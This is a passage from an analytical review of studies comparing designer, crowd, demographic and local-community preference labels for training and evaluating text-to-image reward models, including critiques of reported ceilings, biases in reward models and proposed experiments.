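| Layout: colour accuracy | 57.2% | 54.2% | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| Layout: spatial accuracy | 59.1% | 52.3% | 44.6% | 46.8% |
| Layout: correct text | 61.2% | 53.1% | 50.8% | 41.1% |

The designers agreed most on whether an image contained the right words, correctly spelled, and least on whether its colours went well together. When typography meant the choice and spacing of typefaces rather than correct text, they agreed hardly more than on colour harmony. Agreement was low throughout, and lower on average than the 62.4% that Peng and colleagues found for app screens.

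The designers did not agree well on faults either. On 160 of the prompts they marked whether each image contained invented content, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.14 in one panel and 0.17 in the other. The strictest designer found major inventions in 26% of images and the most lenient in 3%. Most of the disagreement was over whether an image had a minor invention or none.

Averaged over the nine criteria, HPSv2.1 (a later release of HPS v2) matched the designers' majority on 54.3% of pairs, PickScore on 52.2% and LAION-Aesthetic on 49.9%. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that what such models learn from photo-style images doesn't reliably predict designers' judgements.

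However, the test was rather unfair to the models. The designers saw the full brief, but Zhu and colleagues gave only the paragraph about the design's purpose to the two models that read text. PickScore therefore could not account for the instructions to make the heading blue or put the logo in the top left corner. LAION-Aesthetic reads no text. The models' results on the layout panel's criteria are therefore weak evidence of a difference in taste. On the five style criteria, where the missing text probably matters less, PickScore averaged 55.3%. It did best on mood, colour harmony and typographic craft, which are closer to taste than the criteria on which it failed.

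Zhu and colleagues also tested six general models of images and text, which did see the full brief. These scored 50.9% to 53.9% for agreement with the majority. Each model judged every pair twice, with the images swapped, and earned half a point if it changed its answer. The models changed their answers on 44% to 87% of pairs, which pulled their scores towards 50%. When a model gave the same answer both times, it matched the designers on 55% to 66% of pairs, though these pairs were probably easier. All six were open models with at most 33 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

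Training on the designers' own labels helped. Zhu and colleagues put a small network on top of a fixed image-and-text model, and it reached 61.1% accuracy on unseen pairs when it processed both images together. The best version that scored each image separately reached 58.3%, which is the more relevant figure for most tuning methods because they require a score for a single image.

### How well could anyone predict the panel?

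Zhu and colleagues compare the 61.1% with a ceiling of 74.1%, which is the average share of the five designers who voted with the majority. By that standard, the trained model has learned only about half of what it could. They present the ceiling as the accuracy of a single designer against the majority of the other four, but the majority they used includes the vote of the designer being tested.

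The error matters most when the panel splits three to two. If one of the three steps aside, the other four designers are tied. If one of the two does, the rest are three to one against. So a designer never matches a clear majority of the others on such a pair, yet the paper's formula gives 60%. The reported vote splits are enough to work out a corrected figure, counting ties as half:

| Vote | Share of pairs | Paper's ceiling | Two designers agree | One designer against the other four |
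|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Average | | 74.1% | 57.6% | 60.2% |

The flaw is clear if five people vote by tossing coins. Their votes have nothing in common for a model to learn, and the corrected method gives a ceiling of 50%, but the paper's formula gives 68.75%. (The paper lists the coin-toss average as 62.5%, but that is the probability of a three-to-two split.) The designers' votes are therefore much closer to chance than a ceiling of 74.1% suggests, although Zhu and colleagues show convincingly that they are not random.

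A model is comparable to a sixth designer, because its vote did not help decide the majority. A beta-binomial model can estimate how often a sixth designer would agree with that majority. It treats the five designers as a random draw from a larger pool and lets the split in that pool vary from pair to pair. It reproduces the reported vote splits to within half a percentage point. It estimates that a sixth designer would match the panel on about 74% of the unanimous pairs, 64% of the four-to-one pairs and 55% of the three-to-two pairs, or about 61% overall.

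The model trained on TASTE scored 65%, 60% and 60% on those three kinds of pair, which makes it about as good overall as another designer. It was the best of several versions tested on the same data, which slightly inflates its scores. It could still improve, because a model can learn what designers have in common without copying any one person's quirks. On the same assumptions, a model that always picked the image most designers in the pool preferred would match the panel's majority about 76% of the time. A score near the paper's ceiling may therefore be a reasonable target for a model, even though no single designer comes close to it.

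By the same estimate, a sixth designer would match the panel on about 60% of pairs on the five style criteria. PickScore, which was trained only on ordinary users' choices, mostly of pictures quite unlike posters and logos, matched it on 55.3%, about halfway between chance and another designer's accuracy. That makes it a poor basis for tuning a generator, but it does not suggest that designers' and users' tastes are unrelated.

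### Why a lack of voting cycles does not rule out factions

Zhu and colleagues also claim that their panels contain no factions with different tastes, because voting cycles are rare. In a voting cycle, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If five people ranked four images at random, a cycle would occur on 21% of prompts. In TASTE the rate was between 6% and 15%, depending on the criterion. Zhu and colleagues reason that factions would push the rate above 21%, and conclude that the designers must share a weak common order, with some noise.

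Two factions, however, produce no cycles if their members vote consistently. Suppose three designers rank four images A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, D, A, C. The three win every vote, so the majority's order is theirs. The average tau is 0.4, since the four pairs of designers within a faction agree perfectly and the six pairs across factions average zero. Adding some noise would lower tau towards the 0.15 found in TASTE and produce a few cycles. Neither tau nor the frequency of cycles can distinguish this panel from one with a single shared taste. Frequent cycles require at least three factions, with orders such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

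Zhu and colleagues use the claim to recommend one pooled reward model over a mixture of several. If there are two factions, a pooled model would mostly learn the preferences of the larger one. The dataset records which designer made each choice, so it would be easy to check whether the same designers agree with each other from prompt to prompt. Zhu and colleagues report that in each panel one designer was usually in the pair that disagreed most, and they suggest giving such designers less weight or adding a second round of annotation. Giving them less weight risks treating an unusual taste as an error, as described earlier. A panel of five is also too small to show whether a fifth of the profession shares that designer's taste or almost nobody does.

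### Designers' taste or the subject of the pictures?

HPS v2 was trained on the judgments of contract labellers, who mostly compared photographs, paintings and illustrations. In TASTE, designers judged posters and logos full of text. The annotators and the kinds of image both differ, so expertise may not be the only cause of HPS v2's poor predictions.

*PosterReward* shows how much the subject of an image can matter. Lai and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of posters from three recent generators, using only pairs on which at least three of four "professional annotators" agreed. The paper does not say that the annotators were designers. PickScore agreed with the annotators on 44.1% of pairs, HPS v2 on 43.7% and HPSv3 on 41.2%. All three rates are below chance, so the models tended to favour the posters the annotators rejected. On posters from three older generators, which varied more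 in quality, the same models reached 66.7%, 70.8% and 72.9%.

Lai and colleagues then trained their own scoring model on different data. It matched the annotators on 34.1% of the newer posters after training on 100,000 pairs from HPDv3, and on 84.6% after training on 70,000 pairs of posters. The poster pairs were labelled by three general AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than by people. Lai and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least five of six AI judgements agreed.

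So a model can go from worse than chance to very good at predicting professional annotators' choices without any labels from specialists. This does not entirely isolate the effect of subject matter, because the labels came from AI models instead of a crowd, and the newer test posters came from the same generators as the training posters. On the older posters, which came from generators absent from the new training data, the improvement was smaller but still large, from 57.0% to 83.0%. A developer would do well to test how much general annotators' labels on posters improve predictions before paying for designers' labels.

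Zhu and colleagues, who wrote TASTE, have a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. Three of them work at Contra and the other three at Lica World, whose collection of designs supplied the briefs. But they have released their data and code, and the vote splits they report make it possible to correct the ceiling.

### Other tests against specialists in 2026

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, tested 20 large general models and six reward models on fine art, photography and illustration. The benchmark has 1,195 images in 400 tasks, each a small set of images with similar subjects. Ten experts judged each set, and their consensus determined the best and worst image. A model passed a task only if it identified both correctly three times, with the images in a different order each time. The strongest model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced.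 It passed 26.5% of tasks, compared with 68.9% for human experts.

This is a severe test because it requires being right three times. With three images per set, about the average, someone guessing would pass one task in 216. A model that was right 64% of the time in each order, with independent errors, would pass about 26%. The comparison with experts is fair only if they also had to repeat their answers and each was scored against a consensus that excluded their own vote. Some of the gap was also fairly easy to close, since training a model with 35 billion parameters on 2,000 expert examples brought it close to one with 397 billion.

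In a separate study for the *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, eight experts scored images one at a time and also compared them directly. The rankings implied by their scores did not match their direct comparisons well, and the experts agreed with one another considerably more about the best and worst images when they ranked them directly. If a study asks one group to rate images and the other to choose between two, it could therefore find a difference between the groups that comes only from the method.

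The project also runs a public voting site. ACTION, an AI security institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes it as a game in which visitors pick the best and worst of several AI-generated images. If visitors judged the same sets as the experts, the site could provide the missing comparison between specialists and the public.

Scores are much higher on TasteBench, which Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the company Chance AI present in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*. Three experts chose the better item in each of 250 pairs. Of these pairs, 80 were visual (posters, photographs and screens) and the rest were brands, books and technical material. Five general models agreed with the experts on 84% to 91% of the visual pairs and on all the others.

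The pairs were very easy. The three experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250, whereas TASTE's five designers were unanimous on about one pair in six. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, matched the specialists on 84% of TasteBench's visual pairs and 54% of TASTE's. Since a model's agreement with specialists can differ this much between two sets of images, its agreement on one set is weak evidence of whether it has learned their taste.

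The TasteBench team disclosed flaws in how it built the benchmark. In the original files, the better item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have done about as well as the five models, which scored between 94.8% and 97.2% overall. A program that looked only for telltale words in the file names would have scored 91.2%. The team shuffled the order before testing the models. Human annotators can develop a habit of choosing one side, so researchers comparing two groups would need to shuffle the images too.

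Newer models match designers' judgements of interfaces somewhat better. *AUV-Bench* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they agreed moderately with professional designers on how good a screen looked overall. The models were much worse at identifying which design principle a screen had broken.

Some benchmarks refer to professional standards without asking any professionals. In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six generators 403 briefs based on award-winning designs. A single AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then scored the generated images and the award-winning designs, and no designer checked its scores. The generator ArtArk came first, averaging 79.6 on posters against 78.3 for the award-winning posters. This might mean that ArtArk is better than prize-winning designers, but it might equally mean that the AI judge's standards differ from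 the award juries'.

The result also depends on the weight given to originality, since all six generators scored below the award-winning posters on it. Originality counts for 30% of the total. If it counted for more than about 43%, the award-winning posters would have outscored ArtArk's. The benchmark's code is in an online account under ArtArk's name, which is another reason to want an independent check.

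### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether specialists' labels predict what users want, researchers need both groups to judge the same images under the same instructions. The people who wrote the prompts should judge the images first, then other users and designers who see the same prompts. Everyone should judge fit, visible defects and overall preference separately. The images should include photographs, illustrations and posters from current generators, and everyone should judge some pairs twice.

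Researchers could then compare agreement between the groups with agreement inside each one. Suppose two users choose the same image with probability u, and two designers with probability d. If both groups follow the same underlying preferences and differ only in how consistently they apply them, a user and a designer should agree with probability

½ [1 + √((2u − 1)(2d − 1))].

If users agree with each other 62% of the time and designers 68%, cross-group agreement should be about 65% when both groups have the same underlying preferences. Measured agreement at that level would mean that designers want what users want but are more consistent, so their labels would be worth paying extra for. If cross-group agreement were 58%, the correlation between the two groups' preferences would be only about 0.54, and more designer labels would take a generator further from what users want. Cross-group agreement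 might well be 65% for defects and 58% for taste.

The experiment would cost only about $6,000 if five designers each gave an overall preference on 2,000 pairs at TASTE's rate of about 60 cents per choice. The sampling error would be about one percentage point. With more pairs, researchers could also train two otherwise identical reward models, one on each group's labels, and test both on new choices by each group. Comparing how well the two models predicted the prompt writers' choices would show directly whose labels a developer should buy for that kind of image.

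## Differences by country, age and gender

Comparing designers with users overlooks differences by country, age and gender within each group, which a small specialist panel cannot measure. TASTE's ten designers lived in eight countries, so researchers could not distinguish a taste common in one country from the personal taste of the one or two designers who lived there. A large, varied pool can show how groups differ, and it can include people who know things about a picture that most annotators don't, such as what happens at an Iranian wedding.

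### How broad is the broadest pool?

For their Rapidata study, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen asked 144,292 people in 145 countries to compare 4,512 images from DALL-E 3, Flux.1, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3. Rapidata reached them through mobile apps and showed each person the questions in their phone's language. Each pair received 26 votes on each of three questions: which image people preferred, which looked more plausible, and which fitted the prompt better.

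This pool is much broader than that of HPDv3, where nearly nine in ten annotators were between 18 and 40, but it does not match the world's population. Africa and Europe were over-represented, and Asia and North America under-represented. Voters tended to be young, and many did not report a gender. Only people who used one of the apps through which Rapidata distributes its questions could vote.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, whose employer sells such votes, claim that this diversity greatly reduces the risk of bias. They report no comparison of preferences between countries, age groups or genders, so the claim is untested. They also suggest that the shortage of North Americans matters less because North America is culturally close to Europe, but they don't report whether the two regions voted alike, although they had the data to check.

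Averaging the votes would still hide a minority's view, because a group that makes up 5% of voters casts, on average, only 1.3 of the 26 votes on each pair. Over the whole study, however, the group would cast about 35,000 votes on each question, enough to rank the four generators from its votes alone. A broad pool of annotators is therefore most useful when researchers report results by group.

The mix of voters could also affect the published ranking. The preference scores imply that people chose DALL-E 3 over Midjourney only 50.2% of the time. Shifting ten percentage points of the votes from one region to another would reverse the order if the second region's rate of choosing DALL-E 3 were more than about two percentage points lower. Flux.1's lead is much safer, because people chose it over DALL-E 3 about 55% of the time.

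### A bias that most people share

Even a representative pool of annotators would not remove a bias that most people have. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four. They told participants that AI had generated all the faces, although half were real photographs. Of the two real photographs in each set, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. They did this even when told to rank by image quality, and more strongly when told to rank by aesthetic preference.

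Choosing the more beautiful of two photographs of equal quality may just reflect annotators' taste when they are asked which picture they like, but it is an error when they are asked about image quality.

Mannering and colleagues found the same tendency in reward models. They edited 100 faces, changing 40 attributes one at a time, and measured the effect on the scores. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49), a reward model trained on MHP. These models were trained on labels from contract labellers, users and screened crowds, so the bias isn't limited to one source of general labels. It was weaker in ImageReward (0.30), and it disappeared when each image had a detailed caption. ImageReward's annotators had to rate fit and fidelity separately before ranking, which may have drawn their attention away from the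 faces' beauty.

The bias can override what a user asks for. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted its starting noise to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1. The predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In separate experiments, tuning generators with reward models made the faces they generated younger and more often female.

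Art experts might supply different labels, since one study described earlier found that they preferred artworks with less attractive faces. A cheaper remedy is to correct the reward:

adjusted reward = r + b × attractiveness + c.

A separate model estimates attractiveness, and the constants b and c make the adjusted reward depend on attractiveness as little as possible while staying close to r. This adjustment reduced the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

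### Race and gender in reward models

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models change the people in a picture when the prompt doesn't specify their race or gender. They first searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to increase a reward model's score and used a classifier to check who appeared in the new image.

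Optimising for HPS turned 89.2% of the images of non-White people into images that a classifier labelled White. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP, which was not trained on preferences. Optimising for PickScore led another classifier to flag more images as sexual, with increases of 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men.

HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, although their annotators apparently worked mostly in China. HPD v2's labellers were paid in yuan, and ImageReward's staff read the prompts with a Chinese translation. The rankings therefore don't fit a simple preference among annotators for people like themselves. The images, the prompts and the networks on which the reward models were built may matter more. Scores for men's and women's faces also tended to follow the share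 of women in each occupation in the United States, which suggests that the models give higher scores to what is common in pictures of that job. A more diverse group of annotators would not necessarily remove a bias that comes from these sources.

The raters are a more likely cause for LAION-Aesthetics, a scorer that developers have used to filter training images. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) describes an audit by Taylor and colleagues, which found that the scorer gave Western and Japanese artists the highest scores and mainly measured photorealism. The scorer's raters were largely English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. An interest or training in photography may therefore have narrowed the labels.

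Xu's own experiment gives reason for caution about bias measured only on generated faces. He lightened and darkened the skin in 54 generated images and 210 real photographs, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. On the generated faces, LAION-Aesthetics gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four versions darkened the skin by 26 degrees on a standard scale, about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. On real faces, it lightened the skin by 0.2 degrees, too little to distinguish from zero.

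Xu concludes that the scorers mostly penalise any change to the original picture, but on real faces only LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore showed that pattern. HPS v2 favoured lighter skin, by 4.3 degrees. This small shift is in the direction that Abdel Magid and colleagues' results would suggest, but skin tone is only one part of how people perceive race. Xu says his results neither confirm nor refute theirs.

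### Who finds an image harmful

Annotators' backgrounds measurably affect their judgments of whether an image is harmful. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents *DIVE*, a dataset for which 637 people in the United States and Britain judged 1,000 generated images together with their prompts. The researchers recruited similar numbers from 30 groups, each combining one of two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories. Each person rated about 50 images, giving 31,980 ratings in total. The paper also reports a total of 35,164, which appears to include the five harmless images that each person saw as an attention check.

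At $22.50 each, these 637 people cost about $14,300, only slightly more than TASTE paid its ten designers. The money bought far fewer judgements but made it possible to compare groups:

| Chance that the first person gives the higher harm rating | Harmful to you? | Harmful to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Black rater against White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Woman against man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Aged 18–27 against 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

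A value of 0.5 would mean no difference, so age on its own hardly mattered. The differences by gender and ethnicity were modest and became smaller when people judged how others would react. That gives some support to the earlier idea of asking annotators to predict other people's reactions.

A person's background is a poor predictor of their individual opinions. Agreement among all raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.24. The most cohesive group, Black raters aged 18 to 27, reached 0.33. East Asian raters aged 44 or over agreed with one another less (0.19) than with everyone else (0.23), perhaps because this category also included people from the Middle East. A single annotator from each group would contribute mostly a personal opinion, so a developer needs several people per group to learn what its members share.

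Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters to see how much the choice of raters would change decisions. Of the 450 images they had selected for possible bias or stereotyping, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels would each be likely to flag 24 to 28 that panels of other people would pass. That is about 6% of the set, but the share would probably be lower in ordinary use because the researchers had chosen the set to include many disputed images.

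The researchers also compared the 637 people with raters trained in safety policy. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a competition to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures, and five trained raters had already judged each one. A majority of the trained raters called only 24% of the DIVE images unsafe, and they missed many biased images that the 637 people considered harmful.

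This comparison is rather unfair to the trained raters, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images on which the raters had disagreed with one another or with the person who submitted the image. The counts they report for the original collection imply that most trained raters called about 53% of those images unsafe, so the low figure of 24% comes largely from the selection. The trained raters missed fewer sexual and violent images than biased ones, as one would expect if recognising bias takes more cultural knowledge. But Rastogi and colleagues had no record of the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of age, gender or ethnicity.

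They also tried to imitate the groups with a small AI model. With the original prompt, its ratings had almost no correlation with people's (0.02). The correlation rose to 0.23 with a new prompt that told the model to take the perspective of a particular group. However, the new prompt also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, which the original had not. That explanation could have caused the improvement, so the result is weak evidence that the model can represent different groups.

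### What people know about their own culture

Each annotator is the best authority on whether a picture offends them or whether they like its colours. But people who grew up with a custom are more likely than others to know whether a picture shows it correctly.

For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) recruited at least 25 people from each of ten countries to judge images of family life, religion, greetings, etiquette and festivals in their own country. Almost all had been born and raised there and still lived there. They gave 10,911 ratings across 3,637 images, and in 44% of cases they judged that the image did not fully fit the prompt. About half of these failures concerned something stated in the prompt, 31% something only implied, and 18% both. Anyone can check whether an image of a Hindu wedding shows the bride and groom, for instance, but an outsider may not know that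 it should also show a sacred fire.

Raters in Japan and Iran mostly commented on missing details that the prompt had implied, while those in Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil mostly commented on errors in details it had stated. Each country's raters saw different images, so this difference could reflect how well the generators depict each country as much as what the raters care about. Nobody from outside a country judged its images, so it is unclear how many of the errors an outsider would have noticed.

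People from the same country still disagreed a good deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 for fit to the prompt and 0.28 for image quality. A country contains many regions and religions, and someone can know one part of its culture well and another hardly at all.

HPS v2 predicted the CulturalFrames raters' overall scores poorly. Nayak and colleagues suggest that it learned from too narrow a range of annotators and prompts, but they did not test this. Another reason may be that HPD v2's instructions told labellers to put appearance before fit to the prompt, whereas the CulturalFrames raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with fit (0.68) than with image quality (0.45). UnifiedReward, which was trained on general preference data, did better. Its correlation with the overall scores was 0.28, compared with 0.14 for the model it was built on and 0.42 between human raters. General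 labels therefore seem to help somewhat even with images that call for local knowledge. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) instead describes a reward model designed to recognise culturally specific details.

Some of this knowledge can go into the prompt instead of the labels. Nayak and colleagues had an AI model add missing cultural details to 200 prompts that had produced poor images. The images' average score from an automatic judge then rose from 7.3 to 8.4. Because the researchers had chosen the worst prompts, some of the gain might have come from generating the images again.

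Local people don't always correct stereotypes. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected more than 65,000 annotations of everyday things such as cars, cooking pots and shopfronts. Only one person in each of Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia judged each item, so a disagreement about a particular image could be personal rather than regional. Opinions about what was appealing or typical of a region varied by location, and some annotators accepted exaggerated, stereotypical pictures as representative. Hall and colleagues recommend asking people both inside and outside the region, and not reducing their answers to a majority vote.

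One annotator's dissent can matter when judging whether an image demeans a group. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), only the youngest South Korean participant called several images demeaning, because they repeated a "double eyelid" look that the participant associated with harmful pressure over appearance. A majority vote would have discarded this view. Irish participants in the same study were fairly positive about images of families, but remarked on how many of the images included alcohol. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) used three annotators per country, so it was unlikely to capture such minority views.

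### Local people as specialists

Professional credentials do not identify people with this kind of knowledge. A wheelchair user who has never studied design may notice at once that a public square has no ramp, which a professional logo designer may miss. The wheelchair user would normally count as a general annotator, despite being a specialist on questions of access.

In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built a dataset around local knowledge of this sort. Over two years they worked with 30 community organisations in Montreal, including groups for disabled people, immigrants and women. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive, then reduced them to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Residents therefore helped decide what the labels measured as well as which images won. But only 18 people provided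 the labels, making 37,710 comparisons, so the dataset is much narrower than the list of organisations suggests.

Participants with mobility difficulties typically gave images lower scores for accessibility or safety. If those scores reflect obstacles that other people overlooked, averaging them with everyone else's would make the labels less accurate. A low score for invitingness would be easier to treat as a matter of taste.

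Mushkani and colleagues used most of the comparisons to tune Stable Diffusion XL with DPO. Annotators then preferred the tuned model in 32% of new comparisons and the original in 14%, and were neutral in about half. Most of these annotators had also helped create the training data. Two who had joined late and missed the main workshops showed no clear preference. Two people are too few to show whether outsiders would generally see less improvement.

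The tuned model drew clearer paths and more seating but did not reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. Stable Diffusion XL may be poor at drawing these features. The way the researchers combined the labels could also have contributed. Annotators judged each pair of images on up to three criteria, and when their answers conflicted, the researchers counted the image that won on more criteria as the preferred one. An image that looked more comfortable and inviting could therefore win even if a wheelchair user could not enter the space it showed.

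A later account of the project, *The urban right to AI* (2026), treats neutral answers and disagreement as evidence that people dispute the values involved. This interpretation seems reasonable for inclusivity and diversity, where neutral answers were especially common. There is less room to dispute whether a wheelchair user can enter a square, and a developer could require accessible designs first, then use general preferences to choose among them.

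## Training experiments with general and specialist feedback

Small differences between annotators can grow during tuning, so how well a group's labels predict people's choices is only a rough guide to the images that a generator tuned on them will make. The cleanest experiment would tune two copies of one generator, one on specialists' labels and the other on general annotators' labels, with the same images, instructions and training method. No published study appears to have done this. The closest ones also change the images, the reward model or the form of the feedback, so their evidence about annotators is indirect.

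Lai and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image separately with each of four reward models: their own model for posters, HPSv3, UnifiedReward and PickScore. They report that their own model led to better layouts and more accurate lettering. But AI models had labelled its training pairs, so no version learned from designers. The researchers also compared the results only by showing sample pictures. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) applies DPO to preference datasets built with different reward models, but for inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. Replacing those reward models with groups of general and specialist annotators would provide the missing comparison of their feedback.

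The training method can also affect how much a generator learns from general labels. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) tunes two versions of Stable Diffusion to make more attractive images, using only crowd-sourced preferences. The two images in an ordinary preference pair may differ in subject, layout and finish. This method makes both images from the same partly denoised image, so that they differ only in fine detail, and a preference model trained on the crowd's choices picks the better one. The paper reports that the tuned models produced more attractive images than DPO methods did. When a generator seems to lack expert taste, part of the cause may therefore be a training method that doesn't use all the information in general labels.

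### When users ask for unpolished images

A generator trained on labels that accurately describe most people's taste can still fail to produce what a user with a different aim asks for. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue against tuning generators to a universal standard of beauty. They tested prompts for pictures that most people would call bad, such as blurred, badly lit or gloomy ones.

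To write these prompts, they took 300 captions of ordinary photographs and 12 visual qualities from the labelling guide for VisionReward, another preference dataset. For each caption they picked two to four qualities at random and looked up how the guide describes a bad rating for each one. A large AI model then rewrote the caption to ask for those faults. Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the new prompt.

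Reward models then scored both images against the new prompt. Another AI model decided which image fitted the prompt better, and its ratings agreed closely with people's (weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.80). The table shows how often each reward model chose the wrong image, which was nearly always the polished one.

| Scoring model | Source of preference labels | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Mostly screened annotators, with about a third from users | 61.9% |
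| HPSv2.1 | Contract labellers | 43.5% |
| MPS | Crowd annotators | 29.4% |
| ImageReward | Annotation-company staff | 23.8% |
| HPS | Users | 16.5% |
| PickScore | Users | 14.9% |
| CLIP-L | None | 8.7% |

CLIP-L was trained only to match images with text, yet it made fewer errors than any of the reward models, so the prompts were not too complicated for a small model. Preference training seems to have made the reward models score polished images higher even when the user asked for the opposite.

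Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with emotions. They generated happy images, edited them to show sadness, anger or fear, and scored both the original and the edited version against a prompt for the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the edited image higher in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness.

Tuning can pass this bias on to a generator. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX tuned with DanceGRPO to score well on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. For about 64% of the unpolished prompts, its image was no closer to the request than its image from the original caption. When asked for angry faces, it averaged 0.27 on an automatic measure of whether the face looked angry, compared with 0.51 for ordinary FLUX. For happy faces, it scored higher than ordinary FLUX, at 0.61 compared with 0.50.

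A further test used real photographs from AVA, a collection from photography sites. AI models searched it for pictures whose blur, grain or strange exposure seemed deliberate. They found 2,928 and wrote two captions for each, one describing only the content and one also specifying the effect. A generator made a clean picture from the first caption. HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the clean picture against the second. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs with the worn look of old film.

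An AI model's classification of the blur as intentional is weaker evidence than the photographer's own word. The published averages are also only for HPSv3, which did worst in the first test, and PickScore might have done much better. Still, HPSv3 also gives established art low scores. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of twelve on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of image generators.

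### Annotators, instructions or training images?

Guo and colleagues partly blame HPSv3's entry test, which required labellers to agree with artists, and the removal of disputed pairs, where unconventional tastes would mainly show up. Both may well have contributed, but HPSv2.1 still chose wrongly on 43.5% of pairs, although its labellers did not have to agree with artists.

The instructions fit the pattern somewhat better. The two reward models trained only on users' choices made the fewest errors, and those users could give the prompt as much weight as they liked. The guides for HPD v2 and ImageReward generally put appearance first. HPS and HPSv2.1 make a useful comparison because largely the same researchers built both. HPS learned from users and was wrong on 16.5% of pairs, while HPSv2.1 learned from labellers following HPD v2's guide and was wrong on 43.5%. But HPSv2.1's dataset also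 had simpler prompts, real photographs and more generators, so the instructions may explain only part of the increase.

The training images and prompts may matter as much as the choice of annotators. A reward model cannot learn when blur is welcome if its training data contains few requests for blur. HPSv3 also learned from photographs selected for their beauty, and designers and users would probably both choose a beautiful photograph when it is compatible with the prompt. Adding prompts for rough or gloomy pictures might therefore help more than hiring different annotators. Ordinary annotators could probably label the resulting images, since people and the AI judge largely agreed about which image fitted the request.

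The results for users' labels are more mixed in the tuned generators than in the table. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore did not fail the unpolished prompts significantly more often than the original model (p = 0.57), whereas DanceFlux failed them much more often than ordinary FLUX. However, the model tuned on PickScore made the unpolished images less rough than the original model did. They were still rougher than its ordinary images, but the gap in HPSv3 score between the two shrank from 5.2 points to 2.8 after tuning.

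Specialists can also influence a generator through the pictures they make. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) builds preference pairs from professional photographs in HPDv3 and uses them to tune two versions of Stable Diffusion. It keeps only the 512 pairs whose preferred images score highest on PickScore, a model of users' taste, so the generator learns only from professional work that users are predicted to like. The evaluation relies mostly on reward models, including PickScore, but also includes a study with 18 participants. Tuning a generator this way might improve its photographs, but would probably also make them look more polished.

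### Training on painting experts' criteria

*Beyond Binary Preference* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for what makes a painting good or bad, developed with painting experts to capture the reasons that a preference label leaves out. The criteria have seven main branches, including composition, colour and brushwork, and end in 246 pairs of merits and faults. A painting can have both at once. For example, a circular composition may be a merit, while the lack of anything to break up the circle is a fault.

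An AI agent, rather than the experts themselves, labelled the training images by applying the experts' criteria to 10,277 existing paintings. Ten people then checked 100 of the paintings and confirmed 88.7% of the merits and faults that the agent had listed. Accuracy ranged from 82% for shape and form to 96% for colour. The check did not count merits and faults that the agent had missed.

Training has two stages. First, a copy of the generator learns from the paintings, along with descriptions of their content, merits and faults. This teaches it what each merit or fault looks like. The copy then guides the training of the final generator. The method adds noise to a painting and has the copy predict that noise several times, each time with a different description. In the main experiments, these predictions are combined into two targets:

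winner = 2 × (prediction from content and merits) − (prediction from faults)

loser = 2 × (prediction from content, merits and faults) − (prediction from no description).

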